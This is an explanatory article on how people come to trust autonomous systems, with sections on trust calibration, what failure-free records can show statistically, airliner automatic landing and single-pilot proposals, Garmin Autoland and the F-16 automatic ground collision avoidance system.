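# How users come to trust autonomous systems: safeguards, audit trails and unattended operation

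## What trust in automation means and why experience alone cannot settle it

Psychologists study trust in automation to learn when people hand tasks over to machines, and safety engineers study it to learn when the machines are good enough for those tasks. Automation, in the broad sense, is technology that selects data, makes decisions or controls a process on a person's behalf. It ranges from autopilots and driverless trains to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as writing software.

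Some autonomous systems run unattended, with nobody watching and ready to take over at once. Others do their task well, but people still refuse to leave them alone. The difference may come from capability, meaning how well a system does its task, and the results people have seen from it. It may also come from safeguards, which prevent or limit harm when a system errs, such as an automatic stop, a permission limit or an undo, or from audit trails, which are records good enough to reconstruct what a system did and when. Much also depends on who needs persuading, since a passenger, the company that runs a train and the regulator that licenses it rarely look at the same evidence.

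### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to what a system does when they cannot fully check it. This wording comes from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who in 1995 defined trust between people as a willingness to be vulnerable "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that party". In *Trust in automation* (2004), a standard review, Lee and See call this the most widely used definition but prefer to treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal in an uncertain situation. The two definitions differ mainly over risk, because someone can think well of a system and still decline to depend on it where a mistake would do serious harm.

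Reliance is behaviour, meaning what people actually hand over to automation. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because workload, time pressure, self-confidence and the effort of switching the machine on also affect it. Surveys of trust are therefore weak evidence about use. Lee and See cite experiments in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but neglected the automated aids more often.

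Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs. Trusting the system more than its performance justifies is overtrust, and trusting it less is undertrust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* kept following an automated navigation system after it had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that would have helped them.

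Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named the behaviour that goes with each error. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to poor monitoring or poor decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, and is commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. If a dangerous condition arises once in 10,000 hours and the alarm sounds needlessly once in 100 hours, the operator hears a hundred false alarms for every true one and soon ignores them all. Users tend to respond the same way to nuisance activations, in which a safeguard acts when they see no need for it.

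Lee and See divide the information that supports trust into three kinds: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its history and reliability. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use falls within what they intended. People use one kind to infer another. An operator who has seen a controller behave well for a month infers something about how it works, and an operator who knows what its designers intended has expectations before seeing any results. In one experiment by Muir and Moray, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose started out with faith in it and came to judge its predictability only later, the reverse of the order that earlier theory had proposed.

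Lee and See report that trust based on several grounds tends to be stable, while trust based on only one is fragile. That finding comes from research on trust between people and needs some care when applied to machines, which have no motives beyond those of their designers.

### What changes when nobody is watching

Operators need little trust in a machine they supervise. They can correct an error before it does much harm, and they learn something about the machine from it. Once they leave, an error continues until something else stops it, and they may learn of it only from the damage. Lee and See write that trust "supplants supervision" where direct observation becomes impractical. Trust must then be based on something other than watching the machine.

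Monitoring an automated system is a weaker check than it looks. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) drew on process plants and flight decks to explain why people who only monitor become bad at taking over. Manual skill decays without use, so a formerly experienced operator may be inexperienced after months of monitoring. Operators also tend to have to take over when something is already wrong and the task demands more skill than usual, and they lack knowledge of the current situation. Operators who controlled plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a monitor who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time.

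An operator's attention fails sooner than their skill. Citing vigilance experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge claimed that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. The classic remedy, requiring the operator to keep a log, does not help much because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and uses more variables, the operator cannot check those decisions as they are made and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

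Human-factors researchers call a related habit automation bias. People rely on the machine's output instead of looking for themselves, so they miss what it misses or follow it when it is wrong. Lee and See mention the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. People who must approve each step of a coding agent's work stop reading the requests, a habit developers call approval fatigue.

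The fewer errors a system makes, the less practice its supervisor gets, and Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep a human in place as a precaution, although Bainbridge ran no experiment of her own and did not measure how much protection a bored supervisor still gives.

### What could take the place of watching

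The obvious basis for trusting a system is its track record, meaning the results it has produced in use, as known to the person deciding whether to trust it. This falls under what Lee and See call performance. People learn much of a system's track record second-hand. In one study Lee and See cite, participants responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that the false-alarm rate was lower than it really was counteracted the effect.

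A checked safeguard works differently, because it is designed on the assumption that the system will err. The user needs assurance, which is evidence, checked by someone else, that the safeguard will act when it should. Some safeguards are fail-safe, meaning that a fault in them leads to a safe state, such as a stopped train. Bainbridge thought automatic shutdown was the straightforward answer wherever stopping is simple and cheap. An aircraft in the air cannot stop, so something has to stabilise it instead. She argued that failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the process if engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

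An audit trail can prevent harm only by influencing people who know that someone will read it. It also makes repairs and compensation possible, so someone must be answerable for what it records. Lee and See describe the same mechanism between people, who find it easier to trust a stranger when regulation and legal recourse protect them. People trust engineers because of the training and rules that govern the profession, without knowing anything about the particular engineer. Such trust can weaken when the institution behind it is removed, as in one experiment where it declined substantially after the researchers removed a binding contract.

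Being able to switch a system off lets people stop relying on it. In unattended operation, however, nobody is at the switch, so it protects only against harm that develops slowly enough for someone to notice and return in time. Bainbridge also observed that an automatic controller, by correcting for a developing fault, can hide it until the process is beyond control. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

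### How much a clean record can show

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is then e^(−λn). The higher the rate, the more surprising a clean run becomes, and the usual convention sets the limit of surprise at a probability of 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/n.

If a system runs for n hours without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 3/n, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure in that time with a probability of more than 95%. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

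The rule works for separate trials as well as for hours. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators apply it to side effects that no trial participant had. If none of 1,500 patients had the reaction, its true frequency is probably below 1 in 500. *CORE-RL* (2026) makes the same kind of calculation for control software that learned its task by trial and error. Showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 episodes without a failure. With one failure it takes 77 episodes, and with two it takes 105.

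Modest reliability targets can be demonstrated in relatively few runs. Three hundred runs without a failure put the failure rate below 1%, which may be ample for a program whose mistakes the user can undo. Far more evidence is needed where a failure can kill people. Civil aviation applies a rate of one in a billion per hour to catastrophic failures, and demonstrating that rate takes about 3 billion failure-free hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 30 million hours annually and would need a century.

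In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, considered a stricter case, in which a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli thought budgets rarely allow more than ten copies, and with ten the expected wait is about 114,000 years.

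Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same limit in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by asking what a rational observer with no prior opinion should believe. For this observer, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. After a thousand hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of surviving another thousand, and a 95% chance of surviving only about another 53. An observer who already believes strongly in the system may still do so after testing, but the testing adds little support for that belief. In their example, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must more or less believe the million-hour figure from the start.

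A system may be far safer than anyone can show from its record. Testing can realistically rule out a rate of one catastrophic failure in 10,000 hours. If each of 100 critical systems on every airliner failed at that rate, 50 million flight hours a year would bring some 500,000 fatal accidents, far more than actually occur.

The calculation also overstates what the record shows, because it assumes a constant failure rate, an unchanged system and unchanged conditions. Developers repair software after it fails, and a repair can introduce a new fault, so strictly speaking every update restarts the count. Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures are removed first. In figures Littlewood and Strigini give from tests of a command and control system, total test time grew almost twelvefold while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Conditions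 matter as much, since the same operating system can be reliable at one site and troublesome at another, and there is no accepted method for using one site's record to predict reliability at the next.

A clean record is also evidence only if someone would have noticed a failure, which in unattended operation requires some kind of audit trail. The number of trials must be known too. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that AI developers had published and found that the counts behind them were not comparable. One came from repeated runs of a single task, another from a set of tasks with thirty attempts at each. A reported 0% cannot support any bound on the true rate unless the number of trials is reported with it.

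Simulation has eased part of the problem. Looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing makes very long simulated tests feasible. But the simulator may be wrong, and so may the program that decides whether each simulated result was correct. Other kinds of evidence also have limits. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no prior opinion should give it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding next time. A mathematical proof covers only a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

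A safeguard can reduce the testing needed to show that a system is safe. Suppose a machine errs dangerously once in 1,000 hours and its automatic stop fails once in 10,000 demands. If the two fail independently, harm follows once in 10 million hours. Testing could show the machine's rate with 3,000 hours free of dangerous errors and the stop's rate with 30,000 demands free of failures, whereas showing the combined rate directly would take 30 million hours without harm. The stop may also be far simpler than the machine it guards, and so easier to examine. The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that the two fail independently. Programs written by separate teams for the same job tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and Littlewood and Strigini warn against assuming that such failures are independent.

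In practice, deployment begins before the evidence is complete. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), a paper on autonomous vehicles, describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer starts with limited operation and uses each safe period to justify expanding it. Bishop and colleagues, whose work it cites, consider the practice inevitable and have proposed a way to limit the risk as operation expands. Littlewood and Strigini had similarly suggested a less stringent requirement early in a system's working life. They regarded this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not present as a technical finding.

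## Automatic landing in airliners

Airliners can land automatically, with passengers aboard, in fog too thick for pilots to land by hand. Engineers built equipment that could tolerate its own faults, and regulators judged it mainly by analysis and simulation rather than waiting for billions of hours of experience. Airlines first used it in clear weather and took about ten years to progress to dense fog. Two pilots remain in the cockpit throughout, and regulators have so far refused to let airlines remove either one.

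### From blind landing to routine use in fog

British bomber crews in the Second World War sometimes returned in the early morning to find all their airfields under fog. In 1945 the test pilot Frank Griffiths made what is usually counted as the world's first automatic landing, and a British government group, the Blind Landing Experimental Unit, worked on the problem until the mid-1960s. An aircraft can approach a runway along two radio beams, one marking the centreline and the other the path of descent. Because the descent beam becomes unreliable close to the ground, the unit's system relied on a radio altimeter for the last few seconds, when the aircraft must raise its nose and slow its descent. A radio altimeter measures height by bouncing a signal off the ground.

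British European Airways, based in foggy London, wanted this equipment on its new jet, the Hawker Siddeley Trident. On 10 June 1965 a Trident made the first automatic touchdown on a scheduled passenger flight. That October a Vanguard, an older turboprop from the same airline, crashed at Heathrow in poor visibility, killing all 36 people on board. Pilot error caused the crash, which showed that the human pilots people compared the new system with were also fallible in fog. A Trident made the first truly blind landing in scheduled service on 4 November 1966.

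Regulators sort low-visibility landings into categories by how far the pilot can see along the runway and by the decision height, the height at which the pilot must either see enough to land or climb away. The decision height is 200 feet in Category I and 100 feet in Category II. Category III goes lower, and its more demanding forms have no decision height and allow visibility as low as 75 metres. The British authorities cleared the Trident for Category II in February 1968, for the first stage of Category III in May 1972 and for the next stage in 1975.

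### How the equipment survives a fault

If a single autopilot develops a fault at low altitude, it can fly the aircraft into the ground before anyone reacts. Automatic landing systems therefore run several channels, each with a complete set of sensors and computers, and continuously compare their outputs.

If two channels disagree, the system cannot determine which one is wrong. It disconnects, leaving the aircraft in trim and on its path, and the pilot takes over. Engineers call this fail-passive. With three channels, the two that agree outvote the third and complete the landing, which makes the system fail-operational. The Trident had three channels. Other designs are fail-operational with two pairs of channels, and a pair disconnects if its two channels disagree.

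The crew's job depends on whether the system is fail-passive or fail-operational. On a fail-passive approach, one pilot watches the instruments while the other looks for the runway lights. If the pilot sees the lights by the decision height, typically 50 feet, the automatic landing continues, with a pilot ready to take over by eye. Otherwise the crew climbs away. A fail-operational system may have no decision height, because it can finish the landing after a fault. The crew instead uses an alert height, often 100 or 200 feet. They normally abandon the landing if a channel fails above that height and continue if one fails below it.

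Pilots on such a landing keep watch and can still climb away, but they cannot see enough to land the aircraft themselves, so for a few seconds passengers depend almost entirely on the equipment.

### How regulators approve what they cannot test

The approval process begins with what could go wrong. Engineers list the ways in which each function can fail, rank each failure by its worst plausible effect, and then look up how rare it has to be. For large aircraft, European and American guidance uses roughly this scale:

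| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Clearly reduced safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a few serious injuries or deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

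The last figure is a budget worked out from the accident record. When regulators set it, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. New designs were to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in 10 million hours from all systems together. Regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally:

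10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

British regulators had already reasoned in a similar way about automatic landing. Around 1960 they asked for no more than one fatal accident in 10 million automatic landings, about a tenth of the rate they thought pilots had.

Engineers show that a design meets the target by breaking the catastrophe down into failures whose rates they can measure. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Valves, sensors and power supplies fail often enough for their rates to be known from testing and service, and the analyst multiplies and adds these rates to calculate the probability of the accident. Nobody can measure a failure rate as low as the target for software, so regulators assign it no probability and require a very strict development process instead. They also require that no single failure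 can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. All of this depends on correctly ranking failures by the severity of their effects, which went wrong with MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX.

Even a system with no faults can land badly in a gust. Under the European standard for automatic landing, the chance of touching down less than 60 metres beyond the start of the runway must be no more than about one in a million. The same limit applies to putting an outer wheel more than 21 metres from the centreline, which is almost at the edge of a standard 45-metre runway. By the 3/n rule, showing directly that a system meets either requirement would take 3 million landings with no violations. Engineers simulate the landings instead, varying wind, turbulence, aircraft weight and errors in the radio beams, and use a much smaller number of real landings to check the simulation.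 They also repeat the simulations with one condition, such as the crosswind, held at its worst permitted value.

Service experience comes last. European rules of the 2000s generally required an airline new to these operations to make at least 30 landings with the equipment, or 100 if it wanted a decision height below 50 feet. It could make them in good weather. A hundred landings without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%, but they are useful for checking that the airline's own maintenance, crews and runways match what the analysis assumed.

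### What three channels buy, and how a shared fault takes it away

Suppose that each channel fails once in 10,000 hours, and that the part of a landing in which the crew could not rescue the aircraft lasts 36 seconds, or a hundredth of an hour. The chance that a particular channel fails in that time is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million.

With one channel, that is also the chance of losing the landing. A second channel doubles the chance of a disconnection to two in a million, since either channel can now cause one, but the system lets go safely instead of flying into the ground. With three channels, two must fail in the same 36 seconds before the system is lost. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is

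3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 3 × 10⁻¹², or about one in 330 billion landings.

The multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently. Suppose that 1% of channel failures have a cause that disables all three together, such as a software error, a power fault or the same mistake by a mechanic on each channel. The chance of losing the system is then at least

0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million landings.

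That is more than 3,000 times worse. If every flight lasted an hour and ended in fog, it would also be ten times the one-in-a-billion target. A fourth identical channel would not help, so approval includes a separate search for common causes. Engineers check, for example, whether cables for different channels run through the same part of the fuselage.

Some common causes lie outside the aircraft. In November 2011 a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 was landing automatically at Munich when an airliner taking off ahead of it disturbed the centreline beam. The 777 followed the distorted signal and ran off the runway. Nobody was hurt. Airports prevent this in fog by keeping other aircraft clear of the beam, but the crew had chosen an automatic landing in weather for which Munich was not taking that precaution. Automatic landing remained in use after the accident because its approval had assumed a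 clear beam, and investigators could trace the accident to the beam not being clear that day.

### Why airliners still need two pilots

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. Since the equipment can land an aircraft in fog, one pilot may seem enough to monitor it in cruise, the quietest part of a flight. Full single-pilot operation might follow. European rules currently require two pilots on all passenger jets and on any airliner with more than nine passenger seats.

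EASA commissioned a study led by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, which reviewed research, surveyed and interviewed people in the industry, and tested crews in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. The standard was safety equal to that of two pilots on duty. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that this equivalence "can currently not be demonstrated".

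Much of their reasoning concerns what the second pilot does besides flying. The second pilot notices when the other falls ill, which took about 90 seconds on average in one simulation study. Medical screening cannot predict more than half of such events. Cameras, eye trackers and heart-rate sensors are not yet accurate enough to replace the second pilot, especially when the other is only partly impaired. Software that looks for illogical inputs is of little use during cruise, when the pilot may make no inputs for a long time.

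The second pilot also catches mistakes. In one experiment, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion during a medical emergency in the cabin, and the error was discovered only after the other pilot returned to the cockpit. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that replaces this cross-checking.

A sleeping pilot is a poor backup for the one at the controls. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes, and most pilots in one of the experiments found it hard to stay out of the work for a fixed recovery period. In the experiments, one pilot flew alone for up to 150 minutes. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet breaks, so the pilot flying alone may need to leave the controls. That pilot would then count as incapacitated while the other was still half asleep.

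In the simulator, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had been resting, and grogginess had no measurable effect on their performance. However, few pilots took part, and crews reported difficulty working together again after an interrupted rest. The researchers could not estimate how well the systems meant to support a lone pilot would work, because the manufacturers had not given them details. The study therefore found a gap in the evidence and left open whether the idea could be made safe. European rules already let one pilot nap at the controls for up to 45 minutes while the other flies.

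EASA accepted the finding, but only for current cockpits. It now wants manufacturers to develop a "Smart Cockpit" that monitors the crew's alertness, and to prove that it helps in normal two-pilot flights before anyone considers a smaller crew. The Trident's makers had worked in much the same order, using the equipment while the people it might replace were still there to correct it.

Airline pilots are harder to persuade that automation can replace a crew member. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, told the UN's civil aviation body that automation cannot compensate for a missing pilot without compromising safety. *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation* (Kranich, Sen and Pötters, 2026) surveyed 125 current, former and trainee pilots, and 80.8% rejected smaller crews. On a five-point scale, average acceptance was 2.12 for a lone pilot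 during cruise and 1.59 for a lone pilot throughout the flight. Pilots who trusted automation more were more accepting, but the correlation was only 0.32, so differences in trust account for about a tenth of the variation in acceptance.

Kranich and colleagues found no significant link between pilots' job insecurity and their acceptance. Pilots could still be protecting their jobs, because the measure of insecurity was not very reliable and a shared interest in keeping those jobs could affect all the answers equally.

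### An automatic landing with no working pilot

Garmin's Autoland, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first approved in 2020, can already land light aircraft when nobody on board is fit to fly. It starts when someone presses a button, when the pilot has not touched anything for some time or when cabin pressure fails. It then chooses an airport, flies there, announces itself by radio, lowers the flaps and wheels, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

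Autoland can be acceptable without an airliner's redundancy because it is a safeguard for a rare emergency, and regulators compare it with having no pilot at all. If the only pilot collapses, the passengers will probably die without Autoland. Even if it failed in one emergency out of a hundred, it would save most of the people who would otherwise have died. The same failure rate would be intolerable in an airliner that lands automatically with two healthy pilots on board.

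Garmin's Emergency Autoland was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, in circumstances slightly different from those its designers had imagined. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), a Beechcraft King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers left Aspen, Colorado, and lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency systems engaged automatically. The aircraft flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed safely.

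Both pilots were conscious. The operator said that they faced cloud, ice, mountains and an unexplained fault, and decided to leave the system engaged while they monitored it, ready to take over. The system was also "all-or-nothing", so they could not keep some of its functions and switch off others. Controllers and other pilots heard an automated voice announce "pilot incapacitation", and the operator later corrected reports that its crew had been disabled. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quoted the FAA as saying only that the pilot had lost contact with controllers and that the system "was activated".

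These pilots relied on a system that had not previously made an emergency landing. They had its certification, could watch how it behaved and could switch it off, so the landing was not unattended. It is weak statistical evidence of reliability, since one success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 95%. The testing and analysis behind the certificate are still stronger evidence, although King Air Magazine reported that Blackhawk, which had fitted Autoland to the 1984 aircraft in February 2025, said the landing had moved the technology from theoretical to proven.

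### What passengers say they would accept

Passengers played almost no part in approving automatic landing. They could see pilots on board, and few would have known which landings were automatic. Removing a pilot is much more visible, so pollsters have asked about it repeatedly.

The largest of these surveys, by the bank UBS in 2017, had 8,000 respondents. Fox News reported that 54% would probably refuse to board a pilotless plane even at a lower fare, while 17% would be happy to fly on one. Americans were the most willing, at 27%, and the French and Germans the least, at 13%. *1 in 2 People Say They Won't Fly In a Fully Automated Aircraft* (Nusca, 2017) cited the bank's estimate that airlines could save up to $35 billion a year.

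Results from other surveys vary widely. In one by Matt Vance of St. Louis University, described by AVweb, 44% of 1,506 people thought it more likely than not that they would agree to fly without a crew. Among the 355 respondents who read AVweb, an aviation site, the figure was only 36%, so familiarity with flying did not make people more willing. ALPA (2018), the main North American pilots' union, reported that 81% of Americans would not be comfortable flying without pilots. In a global survey for transport unions, the figure was 76%, according to ALPA (2024). Both surveys came from organisations campaigning to keep two pilots. Asking about comfort also overstates refusal, because many people who are uncomfortable on aircraft fly anyway.

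People are more evenly divided about removing only one pilot, and the wording of the question again makes a large difference. In a poll of 1,022 Australians for a pilots' union, AIPA (2023) found that 89% would feel less safe with one pilot than with two, including 65% who would feel much less safe. But when Stewart and Harris (2019), in *Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single-Pilot Commercial Aircraft*, asked British respondents whether they would take a short flight with one pilot, 45.9% of the 109 people in the analysis said they would. These results are compatible because someone can feel less safe and still fly. The British sample was small and consisted of people who chose to respond to an online link.

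Stewart and Harris had first held four focus groups with 18 people in all. Participants regarded single-pilot flying as dangerous until proven safe, and asked for safety records, test results and an explanation of the back-up plan. They saw the second pilot as a safeguard against the first, and every group brought up the Germanwings crash of 2015, in which a co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain.

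In theory, a good safety record might change many minds. *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* (2025) surveyed 312 people, 93% of them aged 18 to 34, and only 23% would definitely or probably board a pilotless aircraft. When asked to suppose that such aircraft had a better safety record than human pilots, 47% said they were likely to fly and another 31% highly likely. No pilotless airliner has such a record, which would take many years to build. The study also asked 15 pilots what would make them accept pilotless flight, and more chose demonstrated fail-safe redundancy (80%) than open safety data from trials (60%).

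Passengers may be reluctant to fly with a single pilot even if it is as safe as flying with two. In an online experiment by Gao, Lu and three colleagues, people preferred flights with two pilots to flights with one, even though safety performance was assumed to be the same. The thought of a lone pilot caused more negative feeling, which lowered their trust and in turn their willingness to fly.

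## Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, pulls it clear and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014. The pilot flies and the automation steps in if the pilot fails, which reverses the usual roles. Pilots can switch the system off, so leaving it on is a form of reliance.

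Many fighter pilots have died by flying working aircraft into the ground, which investigators call controlled flight into terrain. The pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in a target or unconscious from the force of a hard turn. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the automatic ground collision avoidance system, says on its *Auto GCAS* page that such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

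### Why warnings had failed

Engineers had already put six warning systems on the F-16. Amy Burns, who managed the collision avoidance programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed despite them. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and a disoriented one may respond wrongly. The warnings also came too early for pilots who knew exactly where the ground was, so those pilots ignored them or switched them off.

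A ground collision warning that gives the pilot enough time to react will seem premature. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, Niedober, Ho and colleagues traced the history of the automatic system and surveyed 15 of its engineers. They report that even an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery consistently, but pilots consider any intervention premature if it comes more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. They concluded that only an automatic recovery could avoid nuisance activations.

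Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the software locates the aircraft on the map and continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. When that path is about to touch the highest ground ahead, the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and pulls up at 5 G, five times the force of gravity. Pilots learn the same manoeuvre in training. A conscious pilot can pull harder, and the first pilot the system saved did, reaching 7 G and levelling out about 1,300 feet higher than the automatic recovery would have.

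The pilot can also see when the system is about to activate. Two chevrons pointing at each other appear at the sides of the head-up display, which projects flight information into the pilot's line of sight. They move inwards as the danger grows and meet when the pull-up begins.

### Three rules in order of priority

The designers followed three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede, and avoid collision. Preventing crashes is the purpose of the system, but it ranks last, so where the designers could not prevent a crash without also causing needless pull-ups, they were to accept the risk of the crash.

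The first rule exists because a sudden pull-up can itself be dangerous, for example if another aircraft is just above. When the system moved to the F-35, the aircraft's test director said in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights* that "the first objective is to do no harm". The second rule protects the pilot's mission, since a needless pull-up during an attack spoils it. A pilot who has had several needless pull-ups may also switch the system off and lose its protection.

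### The nuisance budget

Engineers ran flight tests in 1997 to learn when pilots would consider an automatic pull-up needless. They worked with Sweden, which had joined the project after American money ran out. Pilots flew at terrain from different angles and pulled up when they reached their comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety so the engineers could tell whether each pilot had pulled up sooner or later than intended.

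The results broadly showed that pilots did not mind an automatic pull-up if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard recovery could still clear the ground. This interval is the nuisance budget. Earlier researchers had tried to define a nuisance by height, which works badly because the same height can be comfortable in level flight and fatal in a steep dive. In 1.5 seconds, an aircraft loses 900 feet when descending at 600 feet per second but only 90 feet at 60 feet per second.

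Suppose that a pilot is diving and that a hard pull-up must begin within 10 seconds to clear the ground. The times below are illustrative:

| Seconds into the dive | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8.0 | Last moment at which a warning would leave the pilot 2 seconds to react |
| 8.5 | An alert pilot reaches the comfort limit and pulls up |
| 9.5 | The automatic pull-up begins if the pilot has done nothing |
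| 10.0 | Last moment at which a pull-up can clear the ground |

An alert pilot hardly ever notices the system, because they will already have pulled up by the time it would act. Burns said the team designed it to activate with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues say it activates at 1.5 seconds, but Niedober and colleagues describe that figure as the total error the software was allowed.

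The software needs such an allowance because its map, its position and its prediction of how the aircraft will respond are all slightly wrong. In a simplified version of the calculation, its estimate of the last possible moment may be out by up to e seconds in either direction. To be sure of never acting too late, it must act e seconds before its estimate. If the estimate was already e seconds early, the pull-up begins 2e seconds before it has to. Avoiding both crashes and nuisances therefore requires

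2e ≤ 1.5, so e ≤ 0.75 seconds.

At a descent rate of 600 feet per second, a timing error of 0.75 seconds equals a height error of 450 feet. With a larger error, the engineers would have to accept either some needless pull-ups or some crashes.

### Persuading the people who paid for it

Work on Auto-GCAS began in 1984, thirty years before it entered service. Part of the delay was technical, since the first version used a radio altimeter instead of a terrain map and worked only in a limited range of flight conditions. But decision-makers also tended to fund combat systems before safety systems. Koltai and colleagues report that some of them believed good pilots do not crash, a view summed up in the phrase "CFIT weeds out the weak" (CFIT is controlled flight into terrain). Supporters therefore argued that Auto-GCAS would improve combat strength as well as safety.

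In 2003 the US defense secretary ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. A study for the Pentagon then found that fighters could meet that goal only with Auto-GCAS. Air Combat Command estimated that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft. Accident rates and costs persuaded these officials, but individual pilots rarely see those figures.

The final development tests, which ended in 2010, included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. By the 3/n rule, this puts the failure rate of a pull-up below about 1 in 560, with 95% confidence, under the conditions tested. Developers also say that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. The National Guard quoted Mark Skoog, the NASA test director, as saying that the team based its tests on past fighter accidents, so the 98% is the share of known kinds of accidents that the system should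 prevent. Both figures fall far short of the certification targets for airliners, but as with Garmin's Autoland, the alternative to automatic action is probably a fatal crash.

### What pilots said about it

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) studied 15 experimental test pilots who had flown with Auto-GCAS. The pilots filled in an online survey and then gave interviews of 20 to 60 minutes, which the researchers searched for common themes. Pilots trusted the system mainly because it had proved able to avoid false alarms, and secondly because it reliably prevented crashes. They also valued the chevrons and the familiar manoeuvre.

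Koltai and colleagues, who report on the same group, asked the pilots to plot their trust against the system's capability on a graph where a diagonal line represented calibrated trust. Most of the 11 who did so began by trusting the system too little and moved towards the line as they gained experience, but stayed slightly below it. Test pilots learn to be suspicious of new equipment, and they described this as healthy scepticism. Even so, most were comfortable with a system that takes over without asking and tells them afterwards.

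Some of their trust came from other people. Pilots said that, before they flew with the system, believing its engineers were competent made them trust it more, and that they would believe a fellow pilot sooner than a manager. Rumours reduced trust, including one that Auto-GCAS had failed in a crash, although the aircraft did not have it installed. Some pilots thought the system would help their colleagues but that they were too good to need it themselves, which could lead them not to use it.

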